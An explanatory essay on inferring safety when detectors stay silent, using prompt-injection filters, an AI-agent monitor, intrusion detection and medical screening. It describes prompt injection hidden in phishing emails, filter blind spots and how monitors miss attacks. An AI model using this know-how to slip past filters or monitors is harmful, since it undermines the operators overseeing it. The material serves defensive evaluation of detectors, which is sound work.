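# Inferring safety from a silent detector, and the limits of self-monitoring

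## Detectors, alarms and missed attacks

A detector is a procedure that examines an event and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Examples include smoke alarms, virus scanners, medical screening tests and software that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour. Detectors can make two kinds of mistake. They can raise an alarm over a harmless event, or stay silent during a real fire, illness or attack. Missed events are much harder to find than false alarms, because a detector's silence looks the same whether nothing happened or it missed something.

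When a company's staff use an AI assistant to summarise their email, much of the assistant's input is written by strangers. A stranger can put instructions in an email, hoping that the assistant will follow them instead of the user's. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* described a phishing campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, whose emails carried hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside an ordinary lure for the human reader.

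Suppose the company puts a filter between the incoming mail and the assistant. A detector that watches a running system is also called a monitor. One day the filter examines 4,000 messages and raises no alarm. Either nobody attacked the company that day or the filter missed an attack, and the log would be the same in both cases.

### From input to alarm

Most filters of this kind use a small language model to give each piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and then compare that score with a threshold. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation page for one such filter, gives example scores of 0.001 for a short greeting and 1.000 for a sentence ordering the model to ignore its previous instructions. A score above the threshold produces an alarm, and the system typically drops the text or stops and asks a human. Otherwise the filter stays silent and the text goes through to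 the assistant.

A high score from a detector does not necessarily mean that an attack is likely. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection filters on the data AI agents receive when they call tools such as email search or a banking interface. One filter, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change.

Whoever chooses a detector's threshold has to trade false alarms against missed attacks. *Intrusion Detection*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, points out that a detector that always raises an alarm misses nothing and one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, though both are useless. Between these extremes, raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, because the share of harmless events that score above it and the share of attacks that do so can only fall or stay the same.

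Reducing a detector's false alarms can make it miss many more attacks. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard at its default threshold of 0.5 caught nearly three quarters of the 432 injected tool outputs, but it also flagged 20% of the 585 harmless ones, or about 117. Liu then changed only the threshold, so that PIGuard flagged just 1% of the harmless outputs, and it caught 9 of the 432 attacks, or 2.1%.

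Developers often set a limit on false alarms first and accept the detection rate that results. One example is *SearchInject*, a system that screens documents before a language model uses them as search results. Its developers chose the threshold that caught the most malicious pages while quarantining at most 0.5% of harmless ones in their calibration data. That threshold, 0.973853, caught 80.4% of the malicious pages. *SearchInject* (2026) acknowledges that this procedure does not guarantee that the 0.5% limit will hold on new data.

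Sometimes no threshold is good enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three types of detector and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) and false alarms on at most 10% of a set of harmless prompts about security topics. No threshold met both conditions for any detector. Shire and Kim chose those prompts because they resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic would presumably cause fewer false alarms. They also found that a threshold's value means little by itself. When they trained one type of detector five times, changing only the random seed, the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

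A detector's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per window or per document. Many detectors cut a long document into overlapping or adjacent windows and raise an alarm if any window scores too high. If each window has a probability p of a false alarm and the windows err independently, a harmless document with N windows sets off an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an example from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a false alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document.

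### The four outcomes

An event is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the count for each outcome in Liu's test of Meta's filter, Prompt Guard 2, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel and banking tasks. The counts are calculated from the rates in Liu's results and the size of the test set, then rounded.

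| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 300 (caught) | 132 (missed) | 432 |
| Harmless | 6 (false alarms) | 579 (correct silences) | 585 |
| Total | 306 | 711 | 1,017 |

In a live system, the operators start with only the bottom row, which shows that the filter raised 306 alarms and stayed silent 711 times. They can read the text behind each alarm and discover that 6 were false. This takes work, but they know which items to check. They don't know which of the 711 silences to check, because a miss and a correct silence leave the same record. To find the 132 misses, they would have to examine harmless and malicious items alike and tell them apart using something other than the filter's verdict.

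Liu knew where the attacks were and so could fill in the silence column. Liu ran the same sequence of tool calls twice, once in a clean environment and once with attacks planted in it, and labeled as injected every output that differed between the two runs. These labels are an example of ground truth, which is knowledge of whether an event was an attack, obtained without relying on the detector.

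With ground truth in hand, the basic rates are simple fractions:

- Sensitivity, written s, is the share of attacks examined by the detector that raise an alarm. Here it is 300/432, or 69.4%. The miss rate is 1 − s, or 30.6%.
- The false alarm rate, written f, is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Here it is 6/585, or about 1%.
- Prevalence, written π, is the share of all events that are attacks. Here it is 432/1,017, or about 42%.

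Prevalence was that high in the test because Liu needed many attacks to measure s. Real prevalence is usually far lower and does not depend on the quality of the detector. The CS 161 textbook considers a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and 5 attacks a day. With 1,000 requests a day, the detector produces about one false alarm a day, and with 10 million it produces about 10,000. Prevalence matters for silences as well as alarms, and we can combine it with s and f to calculate the probability that a silent detector has missed an attack.

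A detector's sensitivity is always measured on a particular set of attacks. Meta's model card for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* reports that the filter caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate in Meta's private test. At the same false alarm rate, Liu measured 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on a second agent benchmark and 10.4% on BIPIA, which hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. These figures are compatible because Meta tested direct attempts to talk a model out of its rules, while Liu tested instructions buried in other material. Anyone who assumes that the 97.5% figure applies to all attacks will expect far too much from the filter.

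An average can also hide a blind spot, a kind of attack that the detector always or nearly always misses. Besides the dedicated filters, Liu tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen, as a judge. It caught 69% and 61% of the attacks in two groups involving code, but only 1% of those that aimed to change how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted *actions* and did not try other wordings. The blind spot may therefore come more from the question than from the model, though an operator relying on that judge would still miss nearly all such attacks.

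### Three causes of silence during an attack

All the figures so far cover only events that the detector examined. An attack can go unnoticed for three reasons: the detector never examined the activity, it scored the activity too low, or it raised an alarm that got lost before anyone saw it.

An intrusion at a US federal agency in 2024 involved at least two of these. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped to investigate, the attackers broke into a public-facing server on 11 July. The agency's security staff noticed on 31 July, when endpoint detection software, which runs on individual machines and watches for malicious activity, flagged a suspicious file on a database server. By then the attackers had also reached a web server that had no endpoint protection, so the absence of alarms from that server was not evidence that it was safe. On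 the first server, the software had detected one of the attackers' tools on 15 July and produced an alert, but nobody at the agency saw it. A test of the software's accuracy would count that alert as a success, even though the staff remained unaware of the intrusion for another sixteen days.

The missing protection on the web server is a failure of coverage, which is the share of activity that the detector examines. Coverage can be low even where a detector is present. The CS 161 textbook explains that a detector placed on the network between a company and the internet receives most web traffic encrypted, and it cannot examine the contents unless the company gives it the keys.

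A detector can examine an attack and let it pass, as Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues showed in *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019). They ran Snort, a popular network intrusion detector, on recorded traffic from a test network in which researchers had staged attacks. Snort compares traffic with a list of written rules, so its equivalent of a low score is that no rule matches. One of the attacks exploited a well-known flaw in Windows file sharing. Snort had several rules written explicitly for that flaw, but none of them fired. Suricata, a similar detector with different rules, examined the same traffic and raised an alert that named the flaw.

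Ficke and colleagues knew that Snort had missed the attack when it raised no alert, because the recording came with tags marking the malicious traffic. But the tags did not mark another attack, delivered in a PDF file, that the dataset's published description reported. Ground truth has to be independent of the detector, but it can still be wrong.

The effects of the three causes multiply. Suppose that 80% of attacks fall within the activity that the detector examines, that the detector has the 69.4% sensitivity from the table, and that staff see nine alarms out of ten. If these shares are independent, staff notice 0.8 × 0.694 × 0.9, or about 50%, of attacks. The coverage and staffing figures are invented, but the example shows how a detector with respectable test results can leave half of all attacks unnoticed. The remedy depends on which cause is at work. Lowering the threshold does not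 help with a machine that the detector does not cover. Where staff already overlook alerts, it may make matters worse by giving them more to read.

### Self-monitoring and external measurement

CISA's investigators learned what had happened before 31 July largely by analysing web logs and traces the attackers had left on disk. This evidence of missed attacks was external measurement because it did not come through the endpoint detector's verdicts. In self-monitoring, a system assesses its own condition or errors from information it holds. For example, an email filter monitors itself when it counts its alarms, tracks its average score and confirms every hour that it is still running. These checks help reveal a crash, but they do not distinguish attacks the filter missed from cases where it was correctly silent.

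Whether a measurement is external depends on where the information comes from, not on who employs the people who supply it. OpenAI, for example, has a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the AI agents that write code inside the company. IT Brief UK reported that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate internal tests, but none at the highest level in any real session. OpenAI also compared the monitor's results with the incidents that employees had separately reported, and the monitor had flagged every one. The employees work for the company that runs the monitor, but their reports came from their own observation, so the comparison is an external measurement. It is limited because employees can report only what they notice.

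By the same reasoning, an independent auditor who reads only the monitor's list of alarms has not measured its misses externally, because everything the auditor knows came through the monitor.

Another way to get evidence from outside is to attack the system on purpose. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which a red team, specialists acting as attackers, compromised the network of a US critical infrastructure organisation. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on endpoint detection. A red team knows what it did and when, so it can compare its record with the defenders' alarms to find which of its actions the detectors missed.

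The company with 4,000 messages and no alarms is left with three questions. How much should a day without alarms lower the company's estimate of the chance of an attack? Can the filter, or the AI system it protects, find its own blind spots using only the information it already holds? If not, how much can outside measurement reveal about the attacks the filter missed?

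## How far silence lowers the probability of an attack

Suppose that 5% of the company's messages are attacks, and that the filter catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless messages. Of 10,000 messages, 500 are attacks, and the filter misses 50 of them. It also stays silent on 9,310 of the 9,500 harmless messages. So 50 of the 9,360 messages it lets through are attacks, which means that silence lowers the probability that a single message is an attack from 5% to about 0.5%.

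### Bayes' rule for silence

The same count works for any detector. Missed attacks make up a share π(1 − s) of all events, and correct silences make up (1 − π)(1 − f). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the missed attacks by all the silences:

P(attack | silence) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here is what happens if π stays at 5% and f at 2% while s changes:

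| Sensitivity s | (1 − s)/(1 − f) | Probability of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.00 | 5% |

The detector in the bottom row raises an alarm on 2% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages, so its silence does not change the probability of an attack. Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that an attack is more likely than harmless activity to raise an alarm.

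The middle column is the negative likelihood ratio, a term from medical testing. It is the share of attacks on which the detector stays silent, divided by the share of harmless events on which it stays silent. Multiplying the prior odds of an attack (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack) by this ratio gives the odds after silence. A ratio of 0.10 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a detector flags a larger share of harmless events than of attacks, the ratio is above 1 and silence raises the odds of an attack.

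The ratio does not depend on prevalence, so it measures only what the detector contributes. The false alarm rate, f, also has little effect on the ratio when it is low. With s at 90%, reducing f from 2% to zero only changes the ratio from 0.102 to 0.100. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on s, which operators usually don't know because their alarm records leave out missed attacks.

The sensitivity, s, can be very uncertain. Prompt Guard 2's sensitivity was 97.5% in Meta's test, 69.4% on AgentDojo and 10.4% on BIPIA. If the chance of an attack is 5% before the filter runs, silence lowers it to 0.13%, 1.6% or 4.5%, depending on which of these sets of attacks the company's real attacks resemble, and the log entry doesn't show which.

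The ratio also applies to the company's whole day of 4,000 messages. Suppose an attacker sends either one malicious message that day or none. The other 3,999 messages are harmless in either case, so the chance that the filter stays silent on them cancels out, and the ratio for the day is the ratio for one message. If the company put the chance of an attack that day at 5%, and the filter performs as it did on AgentDojo, a day without alarms lowers the chance to 1.6%. Several malicious messages would make silence more informative, provided the filter has a separate chance of catching each one. Ten copies of one email don't count as ten chances, because the filter gives identical texts identical scores. The calculation also assumes that the filter was working, and a day without any alarms makes that less certain.

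### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote this motto as a warning against relying on silence. It seems to contradict the arithmetic above, in which silence lowers the probability of an attack whenever s is greater than f.

Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) uses the motto to argue against calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Such a trial is like a detector, where a real difference corresponds to the attack and a significant result to the alarm. One of the paper's examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although its investigators reported a calculation calling for 1,800. If a clinically worthwhile difference existed,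 the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

A trial of two equally good treatments also has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result, by the usual convention. So s and f are both 5%, the negative likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the lack of a significant difference was no evidence that the treatments were equal. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (the range compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

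Altman and Bland thought the problem was widespread. They cited a review of 71 trials that had found no significant results. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to appreciate streptokinase's value because most of the trials were not statistically significant on their own.

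Labelling the streptokinase trials "not significant" discarded useful information. Each trial produced an estimate of the drug's effect, and the estimates were convincing once researchers combined them. Altman and Bland therefore recommend looking at the size of the association and its confidence interval. They made the same complaint in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004) about a trial that had dismissed an operation to remove children's adenoids as ineffective, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in the risk of further ear infections. A filter that records only alarms loses information in a similar way, because with a threshold of 0.5 it stays silent at a score of 0.49 and at a score of 0.001.

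Bayesians reply that the motto is false whenever someone has looked in a way that could have worked. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, takes "absence of evidence" to mean that someone searched for evidence and failed to find it. If the evidence was more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, failing to find it lowers the probability of the hypothesis, at least a little. The probability before a check equals the average of the probabilities after an alarm and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, so if an alarm raises the probability, silence must lower it. In the opening example, the filter raises an alarm 6.4% of the time, and the chance of an attack is then 70%. It stays silent the other 93.6% of the time, and the chance is then 0.5%. The weighted average is the original 5%.

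Stephens illustrates the conditions with bear tracks. If there are no tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up any tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came, so their absence is not evidence. If nobody looks at the snow, a lack of reported tracks is not evidence either. A machine with no detection software, such as the web server in the CISA case, is like snow that nobody looks at.

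So little disagreement remains. In the octreotide trial, s equals f, so the Bayesian calculation also gives silence no weight. Stephens suggests that part of the motto's appeal comes from thinking about trials like this. He also points out that his argument does not show *how much* the absence of evidence should change anyone's mind, which is the more important question for a security team. At the stricter of Liu's two thresholds, the filter PIGuard caught so few attacks that its silence would lower a 5% chance of an attack only to 4.95%. The motto is strictly speaking false here, but a team that believed it would make better decisions than one that took silence to mean there was no attack.

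Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic account on other grounds. Brewer takes the account to say that absence counts when finding evidence is highly expected, but scientists who study the Earth's distant past argue from missing evidence even though they seldom have a strong expectation of finding any. Brewer defends the practice as useful because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating related assumptions. The objection applies to a stricter rule than the one Stephens defends. Under the likelihood ratio, a failed search that had little chance of success still counts as evidence, but only weakly. Brewer's practical point still applies to security, where silence that barely changes the probability of an attack can be a reason to check whether the filter was running and which messages reached it.

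### Why rare attacks favour quiet detectors

When attacks are rare, nearly every silence is correct, even if the detector is useless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and π is 0.002%. The table applies Bayes' rule to this installation. The middle row uses Axelsson's target performance, and the bottom row uses an invented detector with half the sensitivity and a tenth of the false alarms.

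| Detector | s | f | Silences that are correct | Alarms that are real | Intrusions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0% | 0 | 99.998% | (none) | 2 |
| Axelsson's target | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9994% | 58% | 0.6 |
| Quieter version | 35% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9987% | 88% | 1.3 |

An operator who looked only at the share of silences that were correct would see almost no difference between the target detector and one that never raises an alarm. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The base-rate fallacy, Axelsson's main subject, is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test.

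Because intrusions are rare, the chance that an alarm is real depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before the share of real ones fell that low. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Sensitivity matters much less. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from about 67% to 58%.

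Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. The argument is sound, but it gives operators a reason to choose the quieter detector in the bottom row. That detector's alarms are more trustworthy and waste less of the staff's time, and the share of its silences that are correct is lower by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But it misses more than twice as many intrusions. Axelsson didn't recommend trading away sensitivity like this, and his target includes catching 70% of intrusions. However, staff deal with false alarms every day and see no sign of the intrusions the detector misses.

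At PIGuard's default threshold, the negative likelihood ratio was about a third, so silence cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about three. At the stricter threshold, the ratio was 0.99, so silence left the odds almost unchanged.

An operator considering a quieter setting would do better to estimate how many attacks it would miss, by multiplying the expected number of attacks by 1 − s, than to look at the chance that any one silence hides an attack. At Axelsson's installation, a 0.002% chance of an intrusion behind each silence still means two missed intrusions a day.

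### Many silences in a row

Some attacks stay in place long enough for a detector to examine them repeatedly. For example, hidden instructions might sit in a shared document that the filter scans every night. Twenty silent nights justify multiplying the odds of an attack by the negative likelihood ratio twenty times only if the filter had an independent chance of catching the attack each night.

Suppose instead that the filter can never see a fraction u of attacks, and that it has a chance c of catching any other attack on each scan. The probability that an attack survives n scans is

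u + (1 − u)(1 − c)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and u remains. If staff investigate and clear any false alarms, so that these don't affect the calculation, the probability that the document contains an attack can fall no lower than

πu / (πu + 1 − π)

With π = 10% and u = 20%, this floor is about 2.2%. The table shows how quickly the probability approaches the floor if c is 50%, which means the filter catches 40% of all attacks on the first scan. The right-hand column shows the result of wrongly treating every later scan as another independent 40% chance of catching an attack.

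| Silent scans | Correct probability of an attack | Probability if scans were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.86% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.0004% |

After twenty scans, the independent calculation is too low by a factor of more than 5,000. The two calculations agree after one scan, so the company could not learn which to use from a single round of testing.

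For many filters the true position is worse than the middle column. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will miss on the twentieth night whatever it missed on the first. In that case u is the entire miss rate, 1 − s, and every scan after the first is worthless unless the filter or the document has changed. (The floor concerns one attack that persists. Twenty quiet days on which different attacks might have arrived are a different matter, since a silence about yesterday's mail does not clear today's.)

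Cancer screening provides a measured example. The faecal immunochemical test detects adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, by looking for traces of blood in stool. Doctors repeat the test every year or two, but it will keep missing an adenoma that doesn't bleed for years. *Nonbleeding adenomas* (van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues, 2016) compared two computer models of screening, only one of which assumed that the test systematically misses some adenomas. Both were adjusted to match the first round of a Dutch trial. The model without systematic misses predicted more detections in the second round than the trial had found. To match the second round, the researchers had to assume that the test systematically missed 26% of advanced adenomas and 73% of non-advanced ones.

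Those percentages are estimates of u. If someone starts with a 10% chance of having a non-advanced adenoma and u is 73%, no number of negative tests could bring that chance below 7.5%. Repeated screening was still well worth doing. In the model with systematic misses, screening every two years reduced deaths from bowel cancer among participants by 55.2%, compared with 59.0% in the model without them. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how adenomas grow and how the test works being right, but the shortfall in the second round appeared in data from real patients.

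Even a tiny u can matter when someone claims near certainty. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) examined a test that cryptographic software uses to check that a number is prime. Each round rejects a non-prime number with a probability of at least 3/4, so the chance that one survives k rounds is at most 4^(−k). With 64 rounds this is 2^(−128), which cryptographers regard as acceptable. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. If p is the probability of such an error, the chance of accepting a non-prime becomes 4^(−k)(1 − p) + p, which is never lower than p, however many rounds are run. Gunn and colleagues put p at about 2.6 in 10 trillion after a month in memory, which is more than 2^80 times as large as 2^(−128).

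Adding more detectors doesn't remove the floor if they all depend on the same information. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of AI agents, whose agreement can look like independent confirmation even when they all rely on the same evidence.

### When silence is too complete

In the cases so far, more silence has either lowered the probability of an attack or left it unchanged. Gunn and colleagues showed that a long run of identical results can also weaken a conclusion. They imagined a Roman pot that was equally likely to come from Britain or Italy, and a laboratory test for British clay that is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, though, the manufacturer had added the substance that the test detects, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. The first few positive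 results make a British origin more likely. After five in a row the probability starts to fall, because a British pot without the added substance should have produced some negative results by then. With enough positives, the probability drops back to 50%, where it started.

A similar reversal can occur with the document that the filter scans every night. Suppose that each scan of a harmless document has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, and that the attacks the filter cannot detect never set off an alarm. Only 20% of harmless documents would get through 80 scans without a false alarm, which equals the share of attacks that the filter cannot detect. After 80 silent nights, the probability of an attack is therefore back at its original 10%, and it keeps rising with each further silent night. In practice, false alarms tend to recur on the same items, which weakens the effect. Van der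 Meulen and colleagues had to assume that 30% of false positives in the screening trial were systematic too.

For the company with 4,000 messages and no alarms, the more likely hidden fault is that the filter has stopped working. If the filter normally flags 1% of harmless messages, it should have raised about 40 false alarms that day. If messages trigger false alarms independently, the chance of none is about 3.5 in a billion billion. Even if the filter breaks down only one day in a thousand, a breakdown is by far the better explanation for the silence. A broken filter is silent whether or not anyone attacks, so the chance of an attack that day stays at 5% instead of falling to the 1.6% calculated earlier.

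With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the filter would raise a false alarm about once every 25 days, so a fortnight without alarms would be normal. A detector with the low false alarm rate that Axelsson's argument favours can therefore stop working for weeks without its silence looking unusual. Even an hourly check that the program is running would not reveal that its alarm threshold was set too high.

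## Why alarm records do not reveal the miss rate

To work out what a silence is worth, an operator needs a value for s, and the obvious place to look is the detector's past alarms. Each alarm is either a caught attack or a false alarm, so the share of events that raise an alarm is

alarm rate = πs + (1 − π)f

If staff investigate every alarm, they can separate the two terms of this sum. The false alarms give (1 − π)f, which is almost the same as f when attacks are rare. The confirmed attacks give πs, the prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity, but staff cannot work out either factor from this product alone.

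Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent through 1,000,000 sessions and raises 2,100 alarms. Staff investigate them all and confirm 100 attacks. Here are three of the many situations that fit:

| Sensitivity s | Attacks | Caught | Missed | False alarm rate f | Chance of an attack behind each silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.200% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.200% | 0.09% |
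| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.202% | 0.99% |

Every row produces the same log, with 100 confirmed attacks, 2,000 false alarms and 997,900 silences. The monitor catches every attack in the first row and misses 99 out of 100 in the last. If every silent session had been an attack, s would be about 0.01% and the log would be the same. Staff have established only a lower bound on prevalence of 100 attacks in a million sessions.

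Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different combinations of π and s can predict the same data. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the estimate of πs but doesn't separate π from s. With 100 confirmed attacks in 1 million sessions, the 95% confidence interval for πs runs from about 80 to 120 per million. With 10,000 confirmed attacks in 100 million sessions, it runs from about 98 to 102. The narrower interval is still compatible with 100 attacks per million at a sensitivity of 100%, or 10,000 per million at 1%.

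An operator can estimate the total number of attacks by taking a value of s from a laboratory test, but tests of Prompt Guard 2 gave 97.5%, 69.4% and 10.4%. If that filter had flagged the 100 confirmed attacks, the estimated total would be about 103, 144 or 962, depending on the test used. An expert's guess about s would also affect the estimate, no matter how many alarms came in.

### Rising and falling alarm counts

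Suppose the number of confirmed attacks falls from 100 one month to 50 the next, over the same number of sessions. Attackers may have made half as many attempts, or the monitor may have caught half as large a share of them. The count can also stay at 100 while misses increase from 25 to 150, if attacks rise from 125 to 250 and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%.

A rising count is just as ambiguous. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) that the company's removals of hate speech had grown more than fifteenfold since it began publishing the figure. More removals could mean that Facebook had become better at finding hate speech or that people were posting more of it. Rosen also had an estimate of how much hate speech users were seeing, and it had fallen for three quarters in a row.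 That estimate supports the first explanation for those quarters, but it came from a sample of what people viewed, not from the removals.

Staff can count false alarms, which helps a little in interpreting trends. If the false alarm rate stays steady, the monitor probably hasn't broken down or had its threshold changed. But attackers could still have switched to a method the monitor seldom catches, without affecting the false alarm rate.

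### Verification bias in medical testing

Doctors face a version of this problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Confirming whether a patient has the disease may require a biopsy or an operation, which doctors are reluctant to perform after a negative result, so they mostly verify the positives. If researchers then calculate the test's sensitivity from the verified patients alone, the figure comes out too high. This is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983.

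In the invented example below, 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. Doctors verify every positive result and one in ten negative results.

| | Diseased, all | Healthy, all | Diseased, verified | Healthy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Negative test | 40 | 810 | 4 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 64 | 171 |

The test's real sensitivity is 60/100, or 60%. Among the verified patients it appears to be 60/64, or 94%, because the calculation leaves out 36 of the 40 patients the test missed. The false alarm rate appears to be 90/171, or 53%, when it is really 10%.

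Begg and Greenes showed how to correct for this. Since doctors verified one negative in ten, each verified negative stands for ten patients. Multiplying the 4 and the 81 by ten restores the original 40 and 810, and so the 60% sensitivity. The correction works only if doctors chose whom to verify based only on the test result and other facts that the researchers recorded. If doctors picked negatives who looked ill, and nobody wrote down why, multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of missed patients.

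A security team that investigates only alarms has verified none of the cases where the detector raised no alarm. The bottom row of its table, which would hold those verified cases, is empty, so the detector's apparent sensitivity is 100% no matter how much it misses. Scaling up the counts in that row can't correct this, because they are all zero.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for and a large pile of unlabelled ones that may contain more. A team with 100 confirmed attacks and 997,900 unexamined sessions has data like this. In 2008 the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed that the problem becomes solvable if the confirmed examples are a random sample of all the positives. Every positive then has the same chance, c, of carrying a label, and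 for an event with features x,

P(labelled | x) = c × P(positive | x)

Researchers know which events carry labels, so they can train a model to predict the probability that an event is labeled. They then apply the model to some held-out known positives. If these are unmistakable cases, P(positive | x) is 1 and the model's average output is c, the probability that a positive is labeled. Dividing the model's output for any other event by c gives the probability that the event is a positive.

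If the labels come from a monitor's confirmed alarms, c is the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose all 100 confirmed attacks contain a phrase that never occurs in harmless sessions, and a search finds the phrase in 1,000 sessions. Then c is 10%, and the log contains 900 more attacks.

This method can recover s from the alarm records only if the monitor catches attacks at random, but detectors catch the kinds they recognise. An attack in a blind spot is never labelled, and it may look nothing like the labelled ones. The method fails completely for a filter that always gives the same text the same score, because such a filter would have flagged every session identical to a confirmed attack. A model good enough to learn the filter's rule would therefore predict a label for each confirmed attack with near certainty, which would put c close to 100% and imply that the filter misses almost nothing.

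Elkan and Noto's assumption is reasonable when people choose at random which events to examine, but then the labels no longer depend on the alarms.

### The dispute over Facebook's hate-speech figures

In 2021 a public argument about Facebook was about the difference between what the company removed and what it missed. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, published a "proactive rate" for each type of content it prohibited. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the items the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all items it acted on. In August 2021 Rosen reported that the rate was above 90% in 12 of Facebook's 13 policy areas.

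That autumn Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, accused the company of lying about its progress against hate speech. According to one internal document from 2021, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. The Wall Street Journal also obtained internal documents. Its report, partly reprinted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, said a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. The engineer thought getting beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term would be very hard without a major change of strategy.

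Rosen replied that the documents did not show what critics claimed. By October 2021 the proactive rate for hate speech had risen to over 97%, from 23.6% when reporting began. Rosen (2021) accepted in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that the right measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that were views of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Rosen also objected to judging the company by removals alone, since it could show a post to fewer people when its systems flagged possible hate speech with too little confidence to delete the post.

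The three figures have different denominators:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate, over 97% | Removals made before any user report | All removals |
| Leaked estimates, 2% to 5% | Hate speech removed | All hate speech |
| Prevalence, 0.05% | Views of hate speech | All views of content |

They could all be true at once. Imagine 100,000 hateful posts, of which automated systems remove 3,000 and moderators remove another 90 after users complain. The proactive rate is 3,000/3,090, or 97%, although the systems have removed only 3% of the hate speech. If the company makes complaining harder and only 45 removals follow from complaints, the proactive rate rises to 98.5% without any improvement in detection. Facebook seems to have done something like this. According to the documents described by Fox Business, it had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints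 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its technology look more successful than it was.

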